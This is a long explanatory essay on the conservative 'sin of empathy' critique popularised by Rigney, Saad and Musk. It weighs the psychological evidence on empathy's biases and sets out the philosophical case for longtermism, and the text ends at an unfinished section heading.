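# The "sin of empathy" critique, longtermism and the neglect of present people

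## What is the "sin of empathy" critique, and how did longtermism come into it?

The "sin of empathy" critique is a group of arguments, made mostly by American conservatives and evangelical Christians, that feeling other people's pain can corrupt judgement or weaken a society. The pastor Joe Rigney introduced the phrase in 2019. The idea reached a much wider audience in February 2025, when Elon Musk, who was then cutting federal agencies for President Trump, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". Musk also said that people should care about others, but that they need "empathy for civilization as a whole" too. Some critics connected his remark with longtermism, the philosophical view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They charge that both give comfortable people an excuse to neglect those who suffer today.

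### Musk's remark in context

The line about Western weakness was mostly quoted without its context. *Elon Musk’s Comment on Empathy Is Much Worse Than You Thought* (Cohen, 2025) printed the longer exchange because Cohen, a sociologist, thought the short version misleading. Musk and Rogan were complaining about voter-identification laws and immigrants voting illegally. Musk brought up the Canadian marketing professor Gad Saad and his phrase "suicidal empathy", meaning empathy so great that it destroys whoever shows it. Rogan added that people should not let others use their empathy to take control of their state. Musk agreed and described empathy as "a bug in Western civilization" that others were exploiting. He then repeated that empathy is good, provided that people think it through. According to a CNN analysis carried by the Egypt Independent, Musk had also pointed to California's decision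 to open Medi-Cal, its health insurance for people on low incomes, to undocumented residents. CNN's analyst thought the underlying belief was that empathy for individuals harms the collective.

Cohen also reads the remark as an objection to care focused on individuals rather than to care itself, but draws a much darker conclusion. Cohen calls this objection Nazism, because Nazi propaganda trained Germans to put the *Volk* above the disabled child or the supposedly inferior neighbour. In *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous*, the literary scholars Cameron and Jones Square (2025) compare Musk's "civilizational suicide" with the "racial suicide" that eugenicists feared a century ago. They also cite the historian Rob Boddice, who describes eugenic morality as sympathy "for the whole of society".

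Musk does resemble the eugenicists in one respect, since both shift concern from the individual to a group. But public health officials and finance ministers routinely do the same, so this shift alone does not show that Musk shares the eugenicists' aims. The eugenicists also believed that some people were a biological burden on the rest. The Rogan exchange does not settle whether Musk's talk about migrants reflects a belief of that kind.

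### The terms of the dispute

Affective empathy is feeling what another person feels, as when a father's stomach turns at his daughter's stage fright. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels without sharing it, as a good interrogator can. The debate over the "sin of empathy" is mostly about affective empathy, so "empathy" without a qualifier means that kind from here on. Compassion is concern for another person's good, which doesn't require sharing their distress.

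Longtermism comes from a separate debate, which starts from impartiality, the idea that equal interests deserve equal weight no matter who people are or when they live. Partiality gives more weight to some people, such as one's children or compatriots. The best-known impartial theory is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everybody. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good, grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments in the early 1970s. *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk’s mania*, a New York Times article by Purdy that the Deccan Herald also ran, gives a typical example of the movement's reasoning. Money spent on insecticide-treated bed nets in malarial regions saves far more lives than the same money given to a local food bank,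 so it should go to the distant stranger.

Longtermism extends that equal concern to future people. It holds that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, largely because far more people may live then than live now. Strong longtermism holds that the far future is the most important consideration in our most important choices. Critics often conflate the two, but someone can accept the weaker claim and still give most of their money to bed nets.

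### Rigney's argument

Rigney is a pastor and theology professor, and the argument circulated in church circles for years before Musk spoke about it. Rigney's 2019 essay "The Enticing Sin of Empathy" borrows the form of C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, in which a senior devil instructs a junior one, as Moral Apologetics' *No, Wormwood, Empathy is Not a Sin* explains. In 2020 he recorded an interview about the argument with Doug Wilson, a pastor in Idaho. In a more lurid version, Wilson compares victims who demand empathy to a jealous God, in a podcast episode that Baptist News Global credits with launching the campaign. Rigney's book, *The Sin of Empathy: Compassion and Its Counterfeits*, followed in 2025.

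To sympathise, he says, is to suffer *with* someone, while to empathise is to suffer *in* them. "With" keeps a boundary between the comforter and the afflicted, so that "I remain I, and you remain you", while "in" dissolves it. He illustrates this with a person sinking in quicksand. A compassionate helper keeps one foot on firm ground, which stands for truth, reason and justice, and reaches in with the other, whereas an empathetic helper jumps in with both feet. He objects to losing this independent footing, not to strong feeling, because the helper needs it to judge what would actually do the sufferer good and sometimes to refuse a request.

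In *Once More Unto the Empathetic Breach*, a long reply to his reviewers, Rigney distinguishes two senses of "empathy". One is "emotion-sharing", which he regards as natural and neither virtuous nor vicious. The other is "untethered" empathy, which is excessive and overpowering, and which he considers a sin. The commentary in Religion News Service (2025) stresses that he does not object to compassion, and reports one of his main examples, the question "Would you rather have a dead son or a live daughter?" Parents of a transgender child may hear this as a warning about suicide. Rigney describes it as a hostage situation, in which fear and pity take the place of reasons. The example rests on a theological claim he takes from Lewis, that any love, including love for the hurting, becomes demonic once people treat it as a god.

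The most detailed attack on Rigney's language came from Danielle Treweek, a researcher for the Anglican diocese of Sydney, in her April 2025 review "A Sham Trial". She noticed that Rigney distinguishes virtue from vice by the change from "with" to "in", but some fifteen pages later praises compassion because it "resolves to join them in their pain". Elsewhere he urges readers to join the sorrowful *in* their grief. He also treats pity as a virtue in most of the book and as a vice in one passage. She argues that if he drops his central distinction whenever he describes compassion warmly, the reader cannot tell what the sin is.

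Rigney answers that she has misread the grammar. He says he contrasted suffering with someone and suffering in them, not "joining with" and "joining in", and that a person can join others in their sorrow while remaining a separate person. He also says the vicious pity was specifically "the pity of man". He concedes that he uses "empathy" in both a neutral and a negative sense, but points out that he says so near the start of the book and allows that other people use the word well.

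That reply deals with the prepositions but does less for a larger problem. If the sin is defined as care detached from what is true and good, nobody will defend it, and Rigney says as much when he remarks that empathy in his sense does entail unreasonableness. The disagreement is then entirely about *which* feelings are detached, and the definition doesn't settle that. His examples are transgender identity, open borders and clergy who affirm gay relationships. Readers who already reject these things will find the empathy detached, while those who accept them will see ordinary compassion grounded in the facts.

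Part of the quarrel is about the word "empathy" itself. Worthington, in *Empathy and Its Counterfeits*, accuses Rigney of using a pop-culture definition and ignoring the research, which divides empathy into three parts: understanding another person, resonating with them, and keeping oneself distinct from them. On that definition, empathy already includes keeping a foot on firm ground. Rigney good-humouredly compares the word to a ship that Worthington wants to win back from pirates. He thinks it has always been a pirate ship, and would rather sink it and sail under the name of sympathy.

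### Stuckey, Saad and British politics

Allie Beth Stuckey, a conservative podcaster, published *Toxic Empathy: How Progressives Exploit Christian Compassion* in 2024. *Is empathy killing the West?* (Signs of the Times, 2025) quotes the book's definition of toxic empathy, which describes a pressure to go beyond compassion for someone's difficulties and "unquestioningly affirm their feelings". Stuckey then asks what happens when affirmation harms the very people it is supposed to help. If her facts are right, concern for those people is the reason to withhold affirmation, and nobody's good has to be given up for someone else's.

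Saad's argument does require that sacrifice. His book *Suicidal Empathy: Dying to Be Kind* came out in May 2026, with an admiring blurb from Musk, and debuted at the top of a New York Times bestseller list. Freedman (2026), in *The war against empathy*, summarises Saad's thesis that empathy has become maladaptive in modern Western societies, that people help the wrong recipients, and that the damage to truth and self-preservation will end in the society's suicide. The cover shows a lamb with a banner reading "Free the wolves". According to Taylor (2026), in *The strange rise of 'Suicidal Empathy'*, the wolves mostly stand for immigrants, especially Muslims, but also for transgender women, drug addicts, squatters, feminists and socialists. Saad thinks that women are especially prone to suicidal empathy and that people can "inoculate" themselves against it by attending to objective truth.

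Reception of the book has mostly divided along political lines. Goodman's (2026) review in the conservative Washington Examiner, *The Doctor who diagnosed the West*, recommends it as essential. The Oxford psychologist Robin Dunbar praised its account of how "woke culture" is destroying the West. Taylor regards it as a way for Christians to excuse the cruelties of Trump's movement. Freedman is also hostile to Saad, but grants that older thinkers who worried about pity raised questions worth asking, and accuses Saad and Musk of turning those questions into a weapon.

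By August 2026 the phrase had entered British policy. Robert Jenrick, treasury spokesman for the right-wing party Reform UK, proposed to halve welfare spending on working-age adults and, in the Sunday Telegraph, called the current arrangements an example of "suicidal empathy". He argued that leaving young people on welfare is a form of neglect, not a kindness. The slogan came from Saad, but the reasoning, that the benefit hurts the claimant, was closer to Stuckey's. If welfare harms the young people who receive it, follow-up studies of claimants should show this, whereas the claim that welfare is ruining the country has to be checked against the public accounts, and might justify the cuts even though claimants lose by them. Because the slogan covers both claims, a speaker can switch between them. The phrase also came up that month on *Moral Maze*, a BBC radio debate programme. *The right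 says empathy is suicidal* (Grünewald, 2026) presents a conference speech that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave in September as a challenge to populists who equate compassion with weakness.

### The Christian replies

Much of the sharpest criticism has come from other Christians, several of them conservative. Russell Moore, writing in Christianity Today (2025), told young men who enjoy Musk's line that they are buying into the pagan critique of Jesus Christ. He warned that a religion opposed to empathy soon becomes one that coddles sin. Rigney complains, with some justice, that Moore attacks unnamed opponents and does not engage with the distinction between compassion and untethered empathy. In that passage, though, Moore is criticizing Musk's version, which does not make that distinction.

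In *The Unlikely Alliance Between Culture War Catholics and Tech Bro Billionaires*, DeCosse, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, concedes more to the critics of empathy but still rejects their conclusion. DeCosse says that empathy can be exploited, as St Augustine knew, but that Augustine's greatest fear for a society was the lust for domination. DeCosse thinks Musk has the danger backwards, because vast systems of wealth and technology now depend on denying empathy and creating enemies. In *What 'Suicidal Empathy' gets wrong about the human person*, a review for the Catholic magazine *America*, Stephen J. Pope (2026) considers who should get scarce resources and finds that Saad's standards "badly miss the mark".

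Alastair Roberts, who reviewed Rigney for The Dispatch, is the hardest critic to dismiss because he shares Rigney's worry about empathy. He once wrote that among contemporary threats to Christian ethics, empathy "stands out as the greatest." He objects that Rigney warns helpers against being swept away by feeling but says too little about callousness. He cites two of Rigney's social media posts, one of which calls a bishop who affirms gay relationships a snake and an enemy of God's people. Rigney stands by the posts and quotes the psalms on hating evil. He can fairly say that his book tells readers to weep with those who weep. But a warning against excessive feeling will appeal most to people who feel the least for others, and Rigney's defence of the posts does nothing to correct for that.

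### The link to longtermism

In April 2025, Julia Carrie Wong, a features writer at The Guardian, described Musk's remark as part of "a growing wave of opposition to empathy from across the American right". The next month she discussed the roots of this opposition in the Christian right, and its relationship to longtermism, in The Nation's *The Roots of Elon Musk's War on Empathy* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. An earlier episode, *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, featured Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the view's fiercest critics. It presented longtermism as a framework that lets Silicon Valley billionaires "justify ignoring" present crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonies.

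Musk's own record gives the link some support. Purdy recounts that in 2022 Musk reposted a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space, commenting "Likely the most important paper ever written". Musk also called *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill, "a close match to my philosophy". Purdy suggests that Musk had come to see empathy as one more existential threat, after artificial intelligence, falling birth rates and the "woke mind virus". He finds this circular, because whatever Musk is fighting turns out to endanger civilisation.

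The philosophers distance longtermism from Musk. Bostrom told Purdy that Musk seems to follow no particular school and to reach his own conclusions. While Musk was helping to close the American foreign aid agency, MacAskill wrote that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures" and objected that Musk was dismantling institutions on which global cooperation depends. Their denials show that Musk is a poor guide to what longtermists believe, but they don't rule out that the view could reassure someone like him.

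A more basic problem with the comparison is that most of the anti-empathy writers want concern kept close to home, while longtermists want it to be impartial. Saad warns against extending goodwill to outsiders, and in 2025 some American conservatives defended their stance on migrants with *ordo amoris*, a medieval Catholic teaching about the order of love that puts family first and the rest of the world last. For longtermists, a person born in Lagos a thousand years from now counts as much as a neighbour, and so does a migrant who needs a doctor today. An impartial calculation about Medi-Cal would have to count the migrant's gain as much as a Californian's. Longtermism therefore offers no special protection to Western civilisation, and on its face it implies that the partiality Saad recommends is wrong.

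Reasons for caring whether humanity survives do not carry over to questions about who may cross a border or see a doctor in California. Musk's phrase obscures this because he uses "civilization" for two different things. On Rogan's podcast that February, he also talked about extending consciousness beyond Earth, which concerns everybody, present and future. When he talked about empathy, he meant the West and the people he thinks are taking advantage of it.

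The two camps do share a narrower idea, that people may resist the pull of the sufferer in front of them. Rigney's helper keeps a foot on firm ground while somebody pleads, and a longtermist may pass over a plea because the same money could reduce the risk of human extinction. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who wants reasoned compassion to replace empathy, grants a similar permission on behalf of statistical victims, and triage nurses rely on it every shift. Resisting that pull is often right, but permission to do so would also suit someone who never intended to help.

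### Justifying neglect and rationalising it

The word "excuse" recurs throughout the dispute and needs care. Cameron and Jones Square quote Wong on an "ideological architecture to excuse violence and suffering on a mass scale". *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), a Current Affairs interview with Torres, covers, among other things, ideologies that promise "astronomical future value" to rationalise what would otherwise look wrong.

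Justifying giving less to somebody means offering a reason that really does make it permissible. Whether the justification succeeds depends on whether the numbers are right, whether many small benefits can outweigh one grave loss, and whether people who do not yet exist have a claim on anyone. Rationalising means offering a principle for a conclusion one reached on other grounds. Whether someone is doing that depends on facts about the person, and the natural test is whether they would keep the principle if it started to require them to give something up.

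Whether an argument is sound and whether the person citing it is sincere are separate questions. A politician who wanted to cut disability benefits all along may cite a sound argument, and a sincere donor may follow a bad one at great personal expense. Proof that Musk discovered his concern for civilisation only after he had chosen what to cut would not refute longtermism, nor would a perfect defence of longtermism show that he was sincere. The discussion below covers whether the reasons are good, then the evidence about how people use them.

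## Is empathy for particular people a poor guide to helping?

The secular case against empathy is older than Rigney's and rests on experiments rather than scripture. Paul Bloom, then a psychologist at Yale, made it in a 2014 essay and in his 2016 book *Against Empathy: The Case for Rational Compassion*. Much of his field tended toward the opposite view. In a 2016 Carnegie Council talk about the book, also titled *Against Empathy*, he mentioned Martin Hoffman, who thinks all morality develops from empathy, and Simon Baron-Cohen, who thinks evil is simply the erosion of empathy. Barack Obama had complained of an "empathy deficit".

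Bloom's title goes further than his argument, which opposes only affective empathy. He accepts that understanding other people's minds is useful, to con men as well as nurses. He recommends compassion guided by reason in place of shared feeling. In Social Science Bites' interview *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), he still wrestles with the title and says that people talk past each other because everybody has their own notion of empathy.

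### The spotlight

In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, Bloom writes that empathy is "like a spotlight", which has a narrow focus. A person can feel the distress of one or two others at a time but not of a thousand, so anyone who relies on feeling will help a few people and overlook the rest. *Against Empathy*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's book, gives his frequent example that people easily feel for a baby who has fallen down a well but struggle to feel for the billions of people whom climate change will harm.

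In an interview with Guernica, Bloom said that empathy also favours the familiar and one's own group. A second victim doesn't double the feeling, and a millionth adds nothing. Other people can manipulate empathy too. Bloom has pointed out that Donald Trump campaigned on stories of Americans killed by undocumented immigrants, which moved audiences to pity the victims and fear the migrants. In Bloom's experiments, more empathetic people were keener on military action after reading accounts of atrocities. "When most people hear the word empathy, they think kindness. I think war," he says, a line that Rigney quotes, according to Signs of the Times.

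These biases count against empathy only if equal suffering matters equally, whoever the sufferer is. Bloom assumes this and concludes that empathy leads people to give some suffering too much weight and other suffering too little. He also claims that people can do without empathy, because compassion makes them want to help and they can decide how by weighing costs and benefits. A reader could accept that empathy is biased and still doubt that anything else would get people to act.

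The clearest evidence of the bias is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, which Bloom cites. Students heard about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would improve her last years. They could move her up the waiting list, past children in greater need. About a third of the students asked to stay objective did so, compared with about three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. Moving Sheri up created no extra treatment, so children the students had heard nothing about had to wait longer.

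### Does a face attract more money than a number?

Sheri's case is about a queue, while the claim that empathy misdirects charity rests on a different and much shakier set of results. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known of these, from four experiments around a university in Pennsylvania. In one, 121 people each earned five dollars for filling in an unrelated survey, then opened a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. People gave $2.83 on average for Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. Psychologists call this gap the identifiable victim effect.

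Small and colleagues also tested whether thinking would close the gap. Half of their participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Donations for Rokia then fell to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, Rokia received $2.38 when she was presented alone and $1.43 when the statistics appeared alongside her picture. In a third, people who had just done arithmetic gave her $1.19, and people who had just described their feelings about words like "baby" gave her $2.34. Neither warm-up changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

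Later researchers have mostly failed to find the gap. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a tiny correlation of 0.05, and the largest experiments in it showed effects close to zero. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results in 2024, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with a much larger sample and found no sign of the effect. FORRT, a reproducibility network, records the replication outcome as failed on the study's page in its online atlas, *Sympathy and callousness*.

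Other teams have had similar results with different appeals. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. In the first, Americans imagined that a kindergarten had emailed to ask them to help buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Including a photograph of one little girl made no reliable difference to the average offer, which was $64 with the photograph and $73 without it. In later versions, a name and a story about the girl made people feel more, but they offered no more money. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

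A photograph in a charity letter may still have some effect, since Moche and colleagues asked about hypothetical money, whereas Small and colleagues let people give away real dollars. But the original experiment had only about 30 people for each version of the letter, and with groups that small a large gap can easily arise by chance. The replications are better evidence, so a photograph probably has very little effect on donations.

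That weakens Bloom's argument less than it first appears to, because his examples come from the news, not from charity letters. In 1987 the American public sent over $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", who had fallen down a well in Texas. In the experiments, one letter asked for help for Rokia and another for the starving millions. Outside the laboratory, most people in need never have a letter written about them, and a child whose rescue is on television competes for donations with people viewers haven't heard of. Even if a face adds little when every cause gets a letter, empathy could still distort giving a great deal by affecting who gets noticed, which the experiments didn't test.

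A replication of a 2005 study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov supports Bloom on one point, that empathy favours one's own side. It asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give towards a costly drug for sick children. They offered about the same for one child as for eight, and about the same whether or not they saw names and faces. But they offered less, and reported less distress and sympathy, when the children had Russian names and the text identified them as Russian.

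### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

Offering the same amount for eight children as for one fits a pattern that economists noticed decades ago. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Daniel Kahneman later suggested that people were pricing a mental image of a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that this image was the same however many birds would be saved.

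The survey had a flaw, because it also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, and in all three versions that share was small, from well under 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Small and colleagues review evidence that people respond more to proportions than to totals, so ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm them more than ten in a country of millions. Respondents who looked at the percentages would have had little reason to offer more when more birds were at stake. Even so, a hundredfold rise in birds saved raised the average offer by only a tenth.

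It isn't clear that empathy is to blame for people's insensitivity to numbers. Few people empathize with ducks, and participants in the Kogut and Ritov replication ignored the difference between one child and eight even when they saw no faces. An unemotional official who relied on a general impression of how bad things are would probably make the same mistake. Making the numbers explicit seems to help. Moche and colleagues asked some participants what they would give to one child before asking about all 20, a technique called unit asking. This raised the average offer for the group from $47 to $90. The higher offer was still far less than 20 times what people would give to one child, but the first question gave them an amount to multiply.

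### Feeling less for people in the future

Empathy also weakens with distance in time, which matters for longtermism because it is concerned with people nobody has met. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, by Coleman and DeSteno, reports four experiments with 4,698 participants. In the first, people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging in either 2022 or 2047. They felt roughly a quarter of a standard deviation less distress about the 2047 injury, though their estimates of Mary's pain did not differ significantly. A second experiment, about a woman struggling to breathe, had similar results. The pain estimates were slightly lower for the future in both experiments, so people may also have expected a little less suffering in the future cases.

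In the third experiment, Coleman and DeSteno asked 2,448 people how much of $20 they would give to a charity that reduces air pollution, and carried out the choices of five participants picked at random. Those who read that the charity would help people today gave $10.50 on average, and those who read that it would help people 200 years from now gave $9.89. Coleman and DeSteno attribute the gap to weaker empathy, since people also reported feeling less for the future sufferers. But participants chose their donation before they rated their feelings, so some may have played down their concern to match what they had given. Others may have doubted that a donation today would help anybody in two centuries. The gap was small in any case, and people still cared enough about strangers 200 years ahead to give nearly half the money to help them.

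One finding from the second experiment complicates Bloom's view. People who had imagined the woman in 2048 were more inclined to agree that future lives matter as much as present ones, scoring 4.33 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for those who had imagined her in the present. They felt less for the future woman than others felt for the present one, yet imagining one particular future person seems to have led them to value future people more in general. On average, though, participants still preferred treating 3 people now to treating 300 people in fifty years.

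### Do people choose whom to feel for?

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, and Daryl Cameron, who runs an empathy laboratory at Penn State, think Bloom mistakes people's habits of empathy for limits on it. In their view, people have motives for approaching or avoiding empathy. They often avoid it because it can be painful, tiring and expensive, so its narrow focus is partly a choice.

Cameron tested this with Keith Payne in 2011, using photographs of child refugees from Darfur. People felt less for eight children than for one only if they expected a request for a donation afterwards, which suggests that they were holding back their feelings to avoid giving money. In 2019 Cameron and other colleagues had people choose repeatedly between empathising with a person in a photograph and describing that person. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people mostly chose to describe. When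 the researchers led them to believe that they were good at empathy, they no longer avoided it.

Cameron and Payne's result depends on people feeling less for eight victims than for one. Recent large studies have had trouble finding such a drop, so the result needs replication. But Coleman and DeSteno's fourth experiment supports the same conclusion. They asked some participants to spend 30 seconds imagining Mary, a woman living 200 years from now, in as much detail as they could, including her expression and the sounds she made. These participants felt about as much for her as others felt for a woman in the present.

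If Zaki and Cameron are right, Bloom's complaint that empathy can't reach distant people is partly wrong, and may give an excuse to people who would rather not try. Choosing to empathise can change who gets attention, but people still need some other way to account for how many are suffering. Imagining a thousand sufferers one by one, at 30 seconds each, would take more than eight hours, and nobody would finish feeling a thousand times as much.

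### Does reason need empathy to get going?

Other critics accept that empathy doesn't increase with the number of people in need but argue that reason alone won't move anyone to help. In *On the Power and Limits of Empathy* (2024), the philosopher Manuel Camassa argues that empathy is not the foundation of morality but has a central role in it. Small and colleagues point out that the money given for Baby Jessica would have saved more lives elsewhere, but that people might never have donated much of it without her. Charities seem to know this, since they use a poster child to promote a general appeal.

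Bloom answers that compassion can provide the motive. He draws on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, whose volunteers felt worse after training in empathy with people in pain and better after training in compassion. This gives nurses and aid workers a good reason to prefer compassion, which is less likely to burn them out. But it doesn't show that people feel compassion for statistical victims when they feel no empathy for them. The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because if faces do not raise donations in careful experiments, those experiments can't show that people need a face before they will give. Neither side has strong evidence about what gets people to help strangers in large numbers.

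### What the argument supports

Bloom has tried to keep his distance from the politicians and preachers who now attack empathy. When the critic Jennifer Szalai discussed his book alongside Stuckey's and Rigney's in the New York Times in July 2025, he told her that there were "near neighbors to my view which are just calls for cruelty and bias". Musk and Saad think Westerners feel too much for foreigners, whereas Bloom thinks people feel too little for them. The lower offers Americans made for Russian children support his view. Correcting for that bias would mean giving a migrant's interests more weight than most citizens' feelings do.

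Musk could still use part of Bloom's argument. If California pays for the care of an undocumented patient whose story is on the news, other Californians bear the cost but get no coverage. Bloom would count their interests, but he would also count the patient's, so the fact that the patient is easy to pity doesn't show whether California should pay.

Someone who gives $2.83 to a child she can see and $1.17 to children she can't is inconsistent, and she could fix that by giving more to the unseen children or less to the visible one. Small and colleagues say that consistency doesn't favour either, because there is no correct price for a life. Bloom's own premise, however, supports counting the unseen children for more, not the visible one for less. It says we should care about a hungry child whom nobody has photographed because her hunger is as bad as Rokia's, which assumes that Rokia's hunger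 is a full reason to help. A donor who responds by caring less about Rokia therefore gives up the reason for caring about the other child.

With a fixed budget, Rokia may still end up with less. If the same money would feed three other children, an impartially compassionate donor would give it to them, unless people we can identify have stronger claims than people we can't, as some philosophers hold. The donor would still count Rokia's hunger in full, but the three children's hunger would outweigh it. A minister who closes a clinic to help patients nobody sees can make the same argument, if the savings reach those patients.

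In the Pennsylvania experiment, teaching donors about the bias lowered the average gift to Rokia by $1.47 and raised the average gift to the statistical victims by nine cents, so donors gave less overall. This is weak evidence that reflection makes people callous in general, since Maier and colleagues could not reproduce the original gap between gifts to Rokia and gifts to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues also thought that conclusion too simple. They cite a 2002 study in which people decided who deserved subsidised AIDS drugs. When the researchers kept them mentally busy, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients whom they blamed for their infection. When they had time to think, conservatives still gave those patients less, but liberals helped them as much as the others.

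## How does equal concern for everyone lead to putting the far future first?

Bloom's premise was that a hungry child whom nobody has photographed matters as much as Rokia. Longtermists extend this to a hungry child who won't be born until the year 3000. They think distance in time is as poor a reason as distance in miles for counting her hunger less. Anyone who agrees can reach strong longtermism in a few steps, roughly as follows.

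1. Equal interests count equally, whenever people live.
2. Vastly more people may live in the future than live now.
3. Some things that people can do today would improve those future people's prospects, if only by shifting the odds slightly.
4. In deciding how to do good, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which they find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
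5. So in the most important choices, the best option is one that does close to the most possible for the far future.

Critics dispute two assumptions that usually come with the rule about expected value. One is that benefits to different people add up, so that enough small benefits outweigh a large one. The other is that a good life that never begins is a loss, much as a death is.

Most philosophers accept that when wellbeing occurs doesn't in itself affect how much it matters. Economists discount a pound due in ten years because people expect to be richer by then, but discounting wellbeing just because it comes later is harder to defend. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) ask readers to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. Most readers will choose to save the two. Even a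 small discount on future wellbeing would undermine the case for putting the far future first. At 1 per cent a year, with a steady population, everything after the first hundred years would carry at most about 37 per cent of the total weight, however long humanity lasted.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

The enormous numbers come from a paper that Musk reposted in 2022. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run conscious simulations of people.

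In the second half of the paper, Bostrom argues for caution over haste. People today can speed up or slow down the settlement of space by years or decades at most, whereas galaxies last for billions of years, and failing to settle them at all would lose everything. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of permanent failure by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that utilitarians should minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential.

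Bostrom was writing mainly for utilitarians. Beckstead (2013) tried to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions in a Rutgers doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Its main thesis is that, "from a global perspective", what matters most is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. Beckstead called the supporting arguments "highly speculative". He said he did not have great confidence in the thesis and did not think others should, but he wanted readers to accept that it could well be true. In an outline of the project, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, he said that if people significantly relaxed the rule of adding up value and ignoring risk, the far future would matter much less and causes such as health in the developing world would become more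 pressing.

### Beckstead on lives in rich countries

The dissertation's most notorious remark comes from a discussion of what Beckstead calls ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, but it also frees up her parents' time, saves her school money and makes her more productive as an adult. Those effects spread to other people, and if they continue for generations, they could add up to more than the good done to the child. This idea led Beckstead to rank ending the suffering of animals on factory farms lower than before, because he thought it would do little to shape the far future.

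He then applied the same reasoning to human lives. People in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

The context softens this remark. By "important" Beckstead meant only the consequences for the world as a whole, and he set aside questions of justice and special obligation. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes differences in cost, and saving a life costs far less in poor countries, so he wasn't advising donors to move malaria funding to rich countries. He also said that nobody knows how far ripple effects reach.

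But the remark follows once people count what a saved life leads to as well as the life itself. The two people's interests count equally, but one rescue ranks above the other because of what the survivor will produce. Doctors generally refuse to reason like this. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill attributed that refusal to features peculiar to medicine. For instance, patients need to trust their doctors, and a public health service that favoured useful citizens might express an odious view of everyone else. But a philanthropist who ranked countries by productivity might seem to express much the same view, so it is hard to see why the objection would apply only to medicine.

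### Ignoring the first hundred years

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the argument its standard form in a working paper released in 2019 and revised in 2021. The paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection with contributions from both critics and supporters.

The 2019 version centres on Shivani, who wants to spend $10,000 in whatever way would most improve the world. It assumes a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 10¹⁵ future people. In a passage that critics have quoted ever since, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people evaluating actions can "in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers".

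The blogger vmasrani, in *Against Longtermism*, took this to mean that people should simply ignore what their actions do in the next 100 to 1,000 years. That reading leaves out "in the first instance" and "often". The passage describes a shortcut for finding the best option, on the assumption that long-run effects are so much larger that they usually determine which option is best. Greaves and MacAskill were claiming that near-term effects are relatively small, not that suffering in the next century is unimportant. The distinction makes little practical difference to somebody who needs a bednet this year, though, because if near-term effects only break ties, Shivani buys bednets only when her long-term options are about equally good.

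The Global Priorities Institute (2021), where Greaves and MacAskill worked, announced significant revisions to the paper, including a new definition. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) dropped the line about tie-breakers. They now say that, in the most important decisions, every option that is close to best overall is close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so. Those decisions include how a society or a person spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. They don't regard the available near-term benefits as small in absolute terms.

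Greaves and MacAskill also compare near-term benefits only with far-future benefits that people can achieve without doing net harm in the near term. This condition protects people alive now less than it seems to, because the baseline for measuring benefits is one in which the money is wasted. By that standard, a donor who passes over a child at risk of malaria does the child no harm.

### What $100 buys

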